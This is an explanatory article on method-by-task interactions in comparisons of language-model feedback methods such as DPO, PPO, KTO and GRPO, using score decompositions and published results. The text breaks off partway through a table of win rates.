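# Method-by-task interactions: when rankings of alignment methods change from task to task

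## Alignment methods, tasks and the leaderboard score

After pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict the next word across a large body of text, the model is still a poor assistant. Developers train it further, and much of this training relies on judgements of outputs, such as which of two answers a person preferred, whether an answer was acceptable, or whether a sum was correct. A feedback method is a procedure that uses such judgements to change the model. Researchers have published dozens of these methods since 2023, and a team training one model usually has to pick one.

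A team choosing an alignment method can start with a comparison table, which usually has methods down the side, tests along the top and an average in the last column. But the method with the highest average may not be the best one for the team's task, such as writing database queries or answering patients' questions, because that task may not resemble the mixture of tests behind the average and the ranking of methods can change from task to task. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026), a controlled comparison, found that the ranking changed with the size of the model and with the test. How useful the average is to the team depends on what the table's rows, columns and cells represent.

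### The methods in the rows

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes first. The developer collects prompts with good answers, and training raises the probability the model assigns to those answers. SFT uses no judgements of outputs, so it is not strictly a feedback method, but most tables include it as a baseline because most feedback methods start from an SFT model. A known weakness is that nothing in its loss (the quantity that training reduces) specifically lowers the probability of bad answers. In *ORPO*, Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) trained a small model on preferred answers only and found that the probability of the rejected answers rose too.

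Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains the model using human judgements. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes a pipeline in which the SFT model writes two answers to each prompt and people mark the better one. A separate network, the reward model, then learns to give each answer a number, called its reward, that is higher for the answers people preferred. RLHF usually assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers the first answer to the second is σ(r₁ − r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are their rewards and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts any number to one between 0 and 1.

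Next the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the language model towards higher scores. PPO clips each update to limit how much the model changes in one step. It also trains a value model, often about as large as the language model, to predict how much reward to expect, so that a good answer to a hard prompt counts for more than a routine answer to an easy one. A penalty keeps the language model close to the reference model, a frozen copy of the SFT model. This penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, a measure of how far apart their probability distributions are. Without it, the language model can drift towards strange answers that the reward model scores unreliably.

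PPO is an online method, meaning the model produces new outputs throughout training, while offline methods use a fixed dataset. Direct preference optimization (DPO) is an offline method for the RLHF objective that needs no separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the exact solution to the penalised RLHF objective, in which the best model is the reference model with each answer's probability multiplied by an exponential of its reward, then rescaled. Solving that equation for the reward gives an expression in the two models' probabilities, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels because Bradley–Terry preferences depend on the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. The resulting loss needs only preference pairs and the two models.

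Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that if annotators always prefer one answer to another, the Bradley–Terry model implies an infinite gap in reward between them. The penalty for moving away from the reference model then fails, however strong the developer makes it. Unanimous preferences are common in small datasets because a pair may have only one vote. Their method, identity preference optimization (IPO), replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared error around a set target, so widening the gap beyond the target raises the loss again.

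Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO) needs only a label of good or bad on each answer, rather than pairs of answers (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024, *KTO*). Its loss weighs gains and losses relative to a reference point, following Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people value uncertain outcomes. A dataset of n pairs becomes 2n KTO examples, but thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from a product would also work. Odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO), from Hong and colleagues, combines SFT and preference learning in one stage. Its loss is the ordinary SFT loss on the preferred answer plus a weighted term that grows as the odds of the rejected answer rise relative to those of the preferred one.

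Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) returns to online training. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), by Zhihong Shao and colleagues, introduced it for mathematics. For each question, the model generates a group of answers, 64 in that paper. GRPO scores each answer, subtracts the group's mean score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The group mean replaces PPO's value model, which saves a good deal of memory. The scores can come from a reward model or from a short program that checks the final answer. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* documents a widely available implementation that accepts either.

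The survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) classifies these methods by where their data comes from and whether they keep a reference model. The table follows that classification and adds SFT and simple preference optimization (SimPO), whose loss appears in full below.

| Method | Data that goes in | Online or offline | Reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Prompts with good answers | Offline | No |
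| PPO | Prompts, plus a reward model trained on preference pairs | Online | Yes |
| DPO | Preference pairs | Offline | Yes |
| IPO | Preference pairs | Offline | Yes |
| KTO | Single answers marked good or bad | Offline | Yes |
| SimPO | Preference pairs | Offline | No |
| ORPO | Preference pairs | Offline | No |
| GRPO | Prompts, plus a reward model or a checking program | Online | Yes in the original, often no today |

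The entries describe the standard version of each method, but implementations differ. Ethayarajh and colleagues ran a form of PPO that never samples and uses fixed rewards of +1 and −1. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes online forms of DPO. Hugging Face's GRPO sets the weight of the KL penalty to zero by default, which removes the reference model, and it no longer divides each answer's contribution by that answer's length. Rows labelled GRPO in two different tables may therefore refer to different procedures.

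### DPO and SimPO side by side

Some methods differ by very little on paper. The DPO loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Here x is a prompt, a_w is the winning answer and a_l is the losing one. The model being trained gives an answer the probability π_θ, and the reference model gives it π_ref. The constant β controls how strongly the trained model is kept close to the reference, σ is the squeezing function from above, and 𝔼 is the average over the dataset. Each log ratio measures how much more likely an answer is under the trained model than under the reference. The loss falls when this measure rises more for the winning answer than for the losing one.

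Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, use

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|a_w|} \log \pi_\theta(a_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|a_l|} \log \pi_\theta(a_l \mid x) - \gamma\right)\right]$$

where |a| is the length of an answer in tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) and γ is a margin by which the winning answer has to lead. The reference model has gone, a division by length has come in, and there is one new constant. Their reasoning is that a model generating text roughly favours answers with a high average log-probability per token, so training should act on that quantity directly.

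The two losses can differ on the same pair of answers, as an invented example shows. Suppose the winning answer has 100 tokens and the losing answer has 50. The reference model gives them log-probabilities of −120 and −50, and the model in training now gives −110 and −50, a gain of 10 for the winning answer and none for the losing one. With β = 0.1, the expression inside DPO's σ equals 1 and the loss is about 0.31, down from 0.69 at the start of training. Per token, however, the winning answer averages −1.1 and the losing one −1.0, so the winning answer is still less likely by this measure. With β = 2 and γ = 0.5, both within the ranges that Meng and colleagues recommend, the expression inside SimPO's σ is −0.7 and the loss is about 1.10, so training has largely fitted this pair under DPO but not under SimPO.

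Other differences between methods disappear when their losses are rewritten algebraically. In *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?*, Gaikwad (2025) built a procedure that reduces a preference loss to a standard form and applied it to 33 methods. Ten of them, including DPO, share one form. KTO and GRPO do not reduce, in GRPO's case because the weight on a pair of answers depends on which other answers are in the group. The procedure does not apply to PPO, which has no pairs to compare. The equivalence applies only to the loss. Some of the ten methods sample online, and the same loss can produce a different model when it is trained on fresh answers instead of previously collected ones. The method names in a results table therefore don't show how similar two methods are.

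### The score matrix and two kinds of task

Let m stand for a method and t for a task, with M methods and T tasks in all. The score of method m on task t is y(m,t), and the full grid of these scores is the score matrix Y. The aggregate score of a method is the single number made from its row, usually the mean:

$$A(m) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} y(m,t)$$

Other rules for combining a row exist, and the choice of rule can change the winner.

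The main results of Meng and colleagues are a real example of a score matrix. For each of four starting models, they include a grid with ten rows (SFT and nine feedback methods) and five columns of scores. The columns come from only three tests, because two tests contribute two columns each.

"Task" can mean either a training task, the kind of data on which a method trains the model, or an evaluation task, the kind of test the trained model then takes. In *DeepSeekMath*, the training task for GRPO was mathematics, with about 144,000 questions related to two English-language benchmarks, GSM8K (school-level word problems) and MATH (competition problems). The evaluation tasks were those two benchmarks and several others, including the Chinese test CMATH, which *DeepSeekMath* counts as outside the training domain. Meng and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, and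 tested on open-ended conversation.

A team with its own feedback data, such as ratings of medical answers, wants to know which method makes the best use of that data, so it needs a comparison across training tasks. A team that plans to download a model trained on general preferences wants to know how well it will handle medical questions, so it needs a comparison across evaluation tasks. When the columns of a matrix are evaluation tasks, each method is trained once and tested on every task, so comparing eight methods on ten tasks takes eight training runs. When the columns are training tasks, each method has to be trained separately on each task, which takes eighty runs. Most published matrices have evaluation tasks in their columns, so a team with its own data cannot simply read its answer off them.

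### What the cells contain

When a task's questions each have one right answer, the cell usually holds an accuracy, which is the share of questions on which the model's final answer matches the key. Exact matching is easy to run and objective, but it can mark a correct answer wrong because its format is unexpected. The score also depends on how answers are sampled. *DeepSeekMath* gives some scores for a single answer per question and others for a majority vote over 32 answers, which are different quantities under the same column heading.

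Open-ended questions have no answer key, so researchers use an AI judge, a language model that picks the better of two answers to the same prompt. The win rate is the share of prompts on which the judge prefers the tested model's answer to a fixed opponent's. The version of AlpacaEval 2 that Meng and colleagues used has 805 questions, with GPT-4 Turbo as both opponent and judge. Arena-Hard has 500 technical queries and used an older GPT-4 as the opponent, so a 30% win rate means different things in the two columns. Judges tend to favour long answers, so AlpacaEval 2 also reports a length-controlled win rate that corrects for this. MT-Bench has no opponent, and the judge rates answers to 80 questions on a scale from 1 to 10.

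Safety scores commonly count how often a model goes along with harmful requests, as judged by a classifier, another model or a person. Lower is better, so whoever assembles the matrix has to reverse the scale before averaging. A model that refuses everything gets a perfect score unless the test includes harmless requests that look dangerous. Sometimes safety has no column of its own. For example, Ethayarajh and colleagues asked GPT-4 to weigh helpfulness, harmlessness and conciseness in one verdict, so a gain in safety can cancel a loss in helpfulness within a single cell, even before averaging across columns.

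Each cell, whatever its type, is an estimate from a finite set of questions. For a win rate near 50% on 805 prompts, the standard error from the choice of prompts alone is about 1.8 percentage points. Hong and colleagues report uncertainties of about that size for some of their AlpacaEval scores.

### What varies along with the method

The notation y(m,t) omits several things that can change the score. The most obvious is the base model, which is the model the feedback method starts from. Meng and colleagues used both SFT models they had trained themselves on open data and released chat models, whose earlier training is partly secret and may have included RLHF. Base models also vary in size. Ethayarajh and colleagues used models with 1.4 billion to 30 billion parameters.

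The feedback data can change even when the prompts stay the same. For their chat models, Meng and colleagues kept the UltraFeedback prompts but had each model write five new answers to each one. They scored the answers with a small ranking model and paired the best with the worst. The resulting dataset is still offline, but it is much closer to what the model itself would write.

Tuning is harder to hold equal. Every method has settings such as the learning rate and β, and a method that gets twenty attempts at good settings has an advantage over one that gets two. Giving all methods identical settings does not solve this, because a learning rate that suits one loss may work badly for another. According to Lambert, DPO needed surprisingly low learning rates, which people took some months after its release to find. Scores also depend on the random seed, the number that fixes the order of the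 data and the sampling of outputs, so a comparison with one run per method cannot separate a method's effect from chance.

Lambert thinks that, among DPO and similar methods, the choice of algorithm matters far less than the initial model and the data. If so, two tables may rank different methods first simply because their experiments started from different models.

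## What a method-by-task interaction is and when it changes a ranking

Suppose a researcher varies only the method and the task, keeping the base model and the feedback data fixed. Each score then depends partly on how strong the method is in general and partly on how hard the task is. The method-by-task interaction is how much better or worse a method does on a particular task than those two facts would predict. Statisticians estimate it with analysis of variance, a set of techniques for dividing the variation in a table among its sources.

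### Splitting a score into parts

The two-way model writes the score of method m on task t as a sum:

$$y(m,t) = \mu + \alpha(m) + \tau(t) + \eta(m,t) + \varepsilon(m,t)$$

The overall mean is μ. The method effect α(m) is how far method m's average across all tasks is above or below μ, and the task effect τ(t) is how far task t's average across all methods is above or below μ. The interaction is η(m,t), and ε(m,t) is noise, the part that would change if the researcher trained and tested the same method again.

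All the estimates come from averages. Let G be the mean of every cell in the score matrix, A(m) the mean of method m's row and B(t) the mean of task t's column. Then G estimates μ, the difference A(m) − G estimates the method effect, and B(t) − G estimates the task effect. Subtracting all three from the score leaves

$$y(m,t) - A(m) - B(t) + G$$

This leftover combines the interaction and the noise. With one score per cell, no calculation can separate them, because a method that suits a task and a method that had a lucky run can get the same score. Researchers can separate them by training each method several times with different random seeds. Differences between runs in the same cell can only be noise, and any leftover too large for that noise to explain is interaction. Most published matrices have one run per cell. Researchers can still work out how much noise in those matrices comes from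 the choice of test prompts, because that depends mainly on the number of prompts, but they can't work out how much comes from training.

Squaring the estimated effects and summing over all cells gives one sum of squares for methods, one for tasks and one for the leftover. In a complete table, the three sums add up to the total squared deviation of the scores from G, so each can be expressed as a share of that total.

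### A worked example

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, compared DPO, KTO, ORPO, PPO and GRPO, with SFT as a baseline, on two base models, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B. Each of their three testbeds has a source domain with preference labels and a target domain without them. The summarisation testbed goes from informal Reddit posts to CNN and Daily Mail news articles, the question-answering testbed from Reddit's engineering forum to its cooking forum, and the safety testbed from prompts about cybercrime to prompts about violence and physical harm. For summaries and answers, GPT-5-nano compares each output with a human-written reference, and the score is the percentage of comparisons the trained model wins.

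In the study's "source-only" condition, both the SFT stage and the feedback stage use only source data. For summarisation, each method trains one model on Reddit posts, and that model is then tested on both Reddit posts and news. The columns are therefore evaluation tasks. The table below breaks down each score for three of the methods, with Llama as the base model.

| Method | Reddit | News | Row mean | Method effect | Leftover, Reddit | Leftover, news |
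|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 89.87 | 58.09 | 73.98 | +11.76 | +12.53 | −12.53 |
| GRPO | 62.57 | 58.78 | 60.68 | −1.54 | −1.47 | +1.47 |
| PPO | 44.30 | 59.69 | 52.00 | −10.22 | −11.06 | +11.06 |
| Column mean | 65.58 | 58.85 | 62.22 | | | |

The task effect is +3.36 for Reddit and −3.36 for news, so DPO's Reddit score is 62.22 + 11.76 + 3.36 + 12.53 = 89.87. On news, the overall mean and the two effects add up to a predicted score of 70.62 for DPO, but it actually scored 12.53 points lower.

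The total sum of squares is about 1,121. Methods account for 490 of that (44%), tasks for 68 (6%) and the leftover for 563 (50%), so the row and column means leave half the variation in this small table unexplained. The order of the methods also reverses, from DPO, GRPO, PPO on Reddit to PPO, GRPO, DPO on news. A team that picked DPO for its average of 74 and then used it to summarise news would have picked the lowest scorer of the three.

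### Whether the reversal is more than noise

On news, however, only 1.6 points separate the three methods. Whether that gap is more than chance variation depends on the number of test prompts, which Karouzos and colleagues do not state for their win rates. The 500 prompts they mention were for a separate measurement of how varied the outputs are. Many of their news percentages are exact multiples of 0.1 or 0.02, as they would be with 1,000 or 5,000 prompts, so the number is probably in that range.

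For two win rates near 59%, each from n prompts, the standard error of the difference is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.59 \times 0.41}{n}}$$

if the two results are independent. That comes to 2.2 percentage points for 1,000 prompts and 1.0 for 5,000. A gap usually has to reach about two standard errors before researchers treat it as more than chance, and 1.6 points falls short in both cases. It would take roughly 7,300 prompts to get there. The real threshold is probably somewhat lower, because all the methods face the same prompts and tend to win and lose on the same ones, and with 5,000 prompts the gap could be borderline. But this calculation leaves out the randomness of training, and PPO and DPO are also the top and bottom of three methods, a pair whose gap will look large more often than that of a pair chosen in advance. The reversal between DPO and PPO on news could easily be noise.

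The evidence for an interaction is much stronger than the evidence that the ranking reversed. DPO led PPO by 45.6 points on Reddit and trailed by 1.6 on news, a change of 47.2 points. With 1,000 prompts per test, the standard error of that change is about 2.9 points, so the choice of prompts cannot explain it. For these two trained models, DPO's large advantage on Reddit almost certainly disappeared on news, but it is uncertain whether DPO became worse than PPO or merely about as good.

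### Crossovers and changes of spread

The gap between methods a and b on task t is

$$\alpha(a) - \alpha(b) + \eta(a,t) - \eta(b,t)$$

The first two terms are the same on every task. If the last two vary, so does the gap, and that variation is the interaction. The order of the methods reverses, which is called a crossover, only when the interaction terms favour the weaker method by more than the difference in overall strength. If the gap changes size but keeps its sign, the interaction is only a change of spread, and a team would choose the same method for either task.

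You can't tell from a large interaction share which of these has happened. If DPO had scored 60 on news instead of 58.09, it would have come first on both tasks, and the interaction would still have accounted for 47% of the total sum of squares. Only the spread changes when some tasks multiply every gap between methods by a common factor. For instance, a very easy test puts every method near the maximum score and shrinks the differences between them, so the interaction can be large even though the ranking stays the same.

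The full set of source-only results for Llama contains both kinds.

| Method | Reddit | News | Engineering | Cooking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 59.57 | 36.07 | 60.74 | 60.08 |
| DPO | 89.87 | 58.09 | 60.73 | 61.45 |
| KTO | 81.06 | 51.10 | 61.03 | 58.95 |
| ORPO | 60.96 | 35.30 | 54.14 | 58.34 |
| PPO | 44.30 | 59.69 | 55.10 | 58.05 |
| GRPO | 62.57 | 58.78 | 54.89 | 62.00 |

The gap between the best and worst of the five feedback methods is 46 points on Reddit summaries, 24 on news summaries, 7 on engineering questions and 4 on cooking questions. The choice of method therefore matters much more for summaries than for answers, at least when GPT-5-nano is the judge. Karouzos and colleagues found that models trained on engineering questions answered cooking questions like engineers, with explanations about heat and fat, and the judge often rated those answers as helpful anyway. A judge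 that gave more weight to how cooks talk might have found larger differences between the methods.

Adding KTO and ORPO also introduces crossovers that the choice of prompts is unlikely to explain. KTO beat GRPO by 18.5 points on Reddit and lost to it by 7.7 on news, a gap of more than three standard errors if each test had 1,000 prompts. ORPO beat PPO by 16.7 points on Reddit and lost to it by 24.4 on news. The second crossover needs some caution because PPO's settings may have been unsuitable. PPO started from an SFT model that scored 59.57 on Reddit, its training task, and finished at 44.30. Better tuning could lift PPO above ORPO on Reddit too, which would remove the crossover. GRPO improved on the SFT model on both tasks, so its crossover with KTO does not have that problem.

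Even so, neither crossover appears with OLMo, the other base model. There, GRPO beat KTO by 10.2 points on Reddit and 3.2 on news, and ORPO beat PPO by at least 12 on both. On Reddit, DPO was the best of the five methods with Llama but the worst with OLMo, at 40.74. The experiments used fixed random seeds, and each configuration has only one published score, so part of the difference between the base models may be training noise. Still, a general claim about KTO and GRPO based on the Llama table would need to explain why OLMo gave a different result.

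The safety testbed shows how easily one can mistake a change of spread for a crossover. For OLMo without an SFT stage, KTO scored 76.49 on safety and DPO scored 58.12. Put next to Llama's summarisation results, where DPO beat KTO by 7 to 9 points, this looks like a reversal between summarisation and safety. But that comparison changes the base model and drops the SFT stage at the same time as it changes the task. With OLMo and no SFT stage, the two methods almost tied on everything else:

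| Test (OLMo, no SFT stage) | DPO | KTO | KTO's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 41.10 | 41.40 | +0.30 |
| News summaries | 40.10 | 40.00 | −0.10 |
| Engineering answers | 60.02 | 61.25 | +1.23 |
| Cooking answers | 56.69 | 56.99 | +0.30 |
| Safety | 58.12 | 76.49 | +18.37 |

DPO's only lead is a tenth of a point. The interaction is large, but a team with this base model and training procedure would lose almost nothing by using KTO for every task.

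### When the training data changes the picture

Karouzos and colleagues also varied how they adapted each model to the target domain, and they concluded that the adaptation strategy mattered more than the feedback method. In one condition, the SFT stage used a mixture of Reddit and news summaries, while the feedback stage still used only Reddit preferences. With Llama, DPO then beat PPO by 25.2 points on Reddit and 10.4 on news, and GRPO beat KTO by 7.0 and 5.3. Neither pair changed order between Reddit and news, as both had in the source-only results. The earlier reversals therefore depended on both the methods and an SFT model that had not been trained on news summaries. This result does not explain why offline methods lose so much on unfamiliar material.

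The strongest strategy on news was pseudo-labelling. A larger model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, wrote new summaries of news articles, and the researchers labelled these as preferred over the original human-written ones. On news, the Llama scores with this data were:

| Method | Source data only | Pseudo-labelled news data | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 36.07 | 83.37 | +47.30 |
| DPO | 58.09 | 78.50 | +20.41 |
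| KTO | 51.10 | 83.01 | +31.91 |
| ORPO | 35.30 | 82.38 | +47.08 |
| PPO | 59.69 | 61.42 | +1.73 |
| GRPO | 58.78 | 80.19 | +21.41 |

Every method except PPO gained at least 20 points, and these five finished within 5 points of each other. Plain SFT had the highest score. PPO went from the best of the six to clearly the worst. The data had a larger effect than the method for most rows, but PPO's small gain shows that the two also interact.

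Some of this gain may come from the scoring. In a check of 200 pairs, the judge preferred the larger model's text to the human reference 96.5% of the time, so training on that text teaches a style the judge favours. About 10% of the resulting summaries followed a stock pattern that opens with "The article discusses", compared with about 0.2% of the human summaries. The judge did not penalise this repetition because it evaluates one summary at a time. A test that rewarded variety could well rank these models differently.

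### Percentages and log-odds

Whether an interaction exists can depend on the units of the scores. Suppose method A gets 75% of the questions right on the harder of two tasks and method B gets 50%. On the easier task, A gets 90% and B gets 75%. In percentage points, A's lead shrinks from 25 to 15, so there is an interaction.

The interaction disappears when we convert each score to odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. On the harder task, B's odds are 1 and A's are 3. On the easier task, B's are 3 and A's are 9. A's odds are three times B's on both tasks, so its lead in log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds) is log 3, about 1.10, on each. An interaction can also be present in log-odds but absent in percentage points. Leads of 60% over 50% and 95% over 85% are both 10 points, but the first multiplies the odds by 1.5 and the second by about 3.4.

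Psychologists met this problem decades ago in memory experiments, where researchers measure the percentage of items people recall but want to draw conclusions about memory itself. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, argued that conclusions from response probabilities mean little until the researcher specifies how those probabilities relate to the underlying quantity. If that relation is a curve, two effects that add up in the underlying quantity can look like an interaction in the percentages.

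A change of units cannot remove a crossover if it preserves the order of scores, as log-odds do, because the methods then keep their order within each task. If KTO beats GRPO on one task and loses on another, it does so in percentages, log-odds or any other such unit. In a table of two methods and two tasks, let p, q and r be the sizes of the method effect, the task effect and the interaction, so that each cell is the overall mean plus or minus each of the three. The gap between the methods is 2(p + r) on one task and 2(p − r) on the other, so the methods cross only if r is larger than p. Likewise, the tasks swap places in difficulty between methods only if r is larger than q. Some change of units can therefore remove the interaction exactly when r is the smallest of the three, since nothing crosses in that case. *Buy three but get only two* makes the broader point that the smallest effect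 in such a table is always uninterpretable, whether or not it is the interaction.

For DPO and PPO on Reddit and news, p is 11.0, q is 4.1 and r is 11.8. The interaction is not the smallest effect, so changing units cannot remove it. For example, converting the scores of DPO, GRPO and PPO to log-odds only lowers the interaction's share from 50% to 48%. But r exceeds p by 0.8 points, half the 1.6-point gap on news, so the evidence that DPO and PPO swap ranks between the tasks is as weak as before.

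The right units depend on the question. A team that wants to minimize wrong answers should use percentage points, since a 25-point lead prevents more errors than a 15-point lead whatever the log-odds are. But a larger percentage-point lead on one kind of task is weak evidence that a method is especially suited to it, and anyone making that claim should at least check that the lead is also larger in log-odds.

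### The chance that the better method loses

With many tasks, it helps to treat the interactions as random. Suppose tasks come from some large population and that, across this population, method A leads method B by a true average of d points. On any one task, each method's interaction is a draw from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation s, independent of the other method's. A's lead on a new task is then d plus the difference of two such draws. Variances of independent draws add, so that difference has variance 2s² and standard deviation √2·s. Method A loses when its lead is below zero, which happens with probability

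$$P(\text{A loses on one new task}) = \Phi\left(\frac{-d}{\sqrt{2}\,s}\right)$$

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

Averaging over T tasks divides the standard deviation of the interaction by √T. The probability that A comes out behind on the average is therefore

$$P(\text{A loses on the mean of } T \text{ tasks}) = \Phi\left(\frac{-d\sqrt{T}}{\sqrt{2}\,s}\right)$$

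For a lead of d = 2 points and an interaction of s = 3 points, the results are as follows.

| Tasks in the average | Chance that A trails on the average | Chance that A trails on the next single task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | 32% |
| 5 | 15% | 32% |
| 10 | 7% | 32% |
| 20 | 2% | 32% |

A benchmark with twenty tasks will almost always rank A above B overall. For a team with only one task, there is still about a one-in-three chance that B would work better. Adding tasks to the benchmark doesn't reduce that chance, but a larger lead or a smaller interaction would. With s = 3, A would need a true average lead of about 7 points to bring the chance down to 5%.

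The formula leaves out noise, and noise makes observed reversals more common than real ones. If each score also has independent noise with a standard deviation of 2 points, A will appear to lose on a single task about 35% of the time. The formula also assumes that the two methods' interactions are independent, but closely related methods, such as DPO and a small variant of it, probably do well and badly on the same tasks. If their interactions have a correlation of 0.8, the single-task risk falls from 32% to about 15%.

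As more methods are compared, the one with the highest average is the best choice on fewer tasks. Under the same assumptions, if one of eight methods averages 2 points more than each of the other seven, it would be the best choice on only about 28% of tasks, though still more often than any other single method.

All of this requires a value for s, which small tables estimate very poorly. The estimate is the square root of the interaction's sum of squares divided by (M − 1)(T − 1), and it includes noise if there are no repeated runs. For DPO, GRPO and PPO on Reddit and news, that is the square root of 563/2, or about 17 points. But the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9 to 105 points, even if the interactions are normally distributed and the two tasks are a random sample. A study with three methods and two tasks can show that an interaction exists, but a team cannot learn from it how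 often the leading method will lose on other tasks.

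## What controlled comparisons of feedback methods have found

In a controlled comparison, researchers apply several methods to the same starting model and data, so little besides the method differs between rows of the score matrix. Papers that introduce a new method rarely achieve this control, because each uses its own base model, data and tests. Since 2024, several groups have run large controlled comparisons, and their main conclusions conflict. One group reports a stable set of leading methods, while another reports that the ranking reverses as models grow. Both conclusions look weaker after accounting for sampling noise, method settings and scoring rules.

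### PPO against DPO in 2024

Early comparisons focused on PPO and DPO. Companies had used PPO for products such as ChatGPT, while models trained with DPO had many of the best scores on academic benchmarks. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, trained models with both methods on dialogue, safety and two sets of competitive programming problems, APPS and CodeContests. They also tried iterative DPO, in which the model writes new answers, a reward model or software tests label them, and DPO training repeats.

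PPO beat plain DPO in all of the study's comparisons of the two. In dialogue, GPT-4 preferred PPO's answer 42% of the time and DPO's 30%, and the rest were ties. On CodeContests, a 34-billion-parameter model trained with PPO solved 22.4% of the problems, while the DPO model solved none and often wrote meaningless code. PPO did not always beat the other methods. After safety training, Llama 2 gave safe answers 99.9% of the time with iterative DPO and 99.5% with PPO, although PPO's answers were much more helpful. On APPS, a 7-billion-parameter model did slightly better with SFT alone than with PPO.

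The experiments on PPO's settings are the most directly relevant to method-by-task interactions. The dialogue scores below come from a reward model that was not used in training, and the APPS scores are the share of introductory problems that a 34-billion-parameter model solved in five attempts.

| Training | Dialogue score | APPS, introductory |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.532 | 38.6% |
| Iterative DPO | 0.678 | 34.2% |
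| PPO, initial settings | 0.706 | 18.0% |
| PPO, improved settings | 0.718 | 44.4% |

In Xu and colleagues' experiments, PPO with its initial settings beat iterative DPO on dialogue but lost to it by 16 points on code. They removed this crossover by using larger batches, letting the reference model slowly follow the model in training, and rescaling the signal that measures how much better an answer did than expected. These changes added 26 points on the coding benchmark APPS and almost nothing on dialogue. Poor tuning can therefore hurt a method on only one task, making the method look unsuited to that task.

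Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, also varied the training data. They trained Tülu 2, a 13-billion-parameter model, with each method on five preference datasets, cutting the larger ones to 60,908 examples. They tested the resulting models on eleven benchmarks in six categories. PPO led by 0.7 points on average, a statistically significant difference, but its lead varied with the category and the dataset. The table gives PPO's score minus DPO's in the three categories where the average gap was largest.

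| Training data | Coding | Safety | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | +4.0 | +0.6 | −2.0 |
| Chatbot Arena | +0.5 | +12.1 | −2.7 |
| HH-RLHF | +1.7 | −0.6 | −2.0 |
| Nectar | +6.6 | −0.7 | −8.0 |
| UltraFeedback | +1.8 | −0.1 | +2.2 |
| Mean | +2.9 | +2.3 | −2.5 |

PPO did better on coding with every dataset. Its average lead on safety came entirely from Chatbot Arena, a collection of votes by visitors to a website that compares chatbots. Training on those votes made both models less safe, but the decline was smaller for the PPO model. With the other four datasets, the two methods were nearly equal on safety.

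The averages also suggest a crossover, with PPO better at coding and DPO more truthful. DPO led on truthfulness with four datasets, but PPO led with UltraFeedback, which produced the best models overall. If the five datasets are treated as a sample of possible datasets, DPO's average lead is only about 1.5 standard errors from zero, so a team using a sixth dataset could not rely on it. When Ivison and colleagues repeated the UltraFeedback comparison with Llama 3 8B, DPO led on truthfulness by 1.8 points, but PPO led by 1.4 points when it used a larger reward model. Gaps of this size could easily be chance, because the truthfulness test, TruthfulQA, has 817 questions.

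They also found that as PPO training continued, some scores, such as AlpacaEval's, kept rising while scores on GSM8K and on a test of following precise instructions fell. So whether PPO beats another method on a given test may depend partly on when the researcher stops training.

### A leading group across two tasks

The main evidence that some methods lead regardless of the task comes from *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, by Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025). They compared sixteen or seventeen algorithms (they give both numbers, and their table of win rates has eighteen rows) in more than 3,500 training runs, all starting from a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts and answering Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness prompts. This made three settings, because they ran the whole summarisation comparison twice, once with a learned reward model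 and once with a rule that rewards overlap with a reference summary and penalises length.

This study is especially useful to a team with its own feedback data because its columns are training tasks, with a separate model trained for each method and task, and because each method was tuned separately. The tuning searched over three values for each of three settings, so no method had to run on settings that suited another method.

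Spangher and colleagues name IPO, DPO, REINFORCE, GRPO and best-of-N as consistent leaders. REINFORCE is an older reinforcement learning method that raises the probability of sampled answers in proportion to their reward. A common version first subtracts a baseline, which is the reward the model's answers would normally get. Best-of-N trains the model to imitate the best of several of its own answers. The study uses an online version of DPO.

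The table shows how often each method's model beat the SFT model it started from, according to two automatic evaluators with 2 billion and 7 billion parameters.

| Method | Summaries, 2B evaluator | Summaries, 7B evaluator | Helpful/harmless, 2B evaluator | Helpful/harmless, 7B evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 62% | 69% | 67% | 69% |
| GRPO | 65% | 75% | 63% | 68% |
| REINFORCE with baseline | 66% | 69% | 64% | 69% |
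| IPO | 66% | 69% | 48% | 51% |
| Best-of-N | 64% | 68% | 52% | 58% |
| PPO | 54% | 58% | 57% | 59% |
| KTO | 52% | 57% | 56% | 59% |

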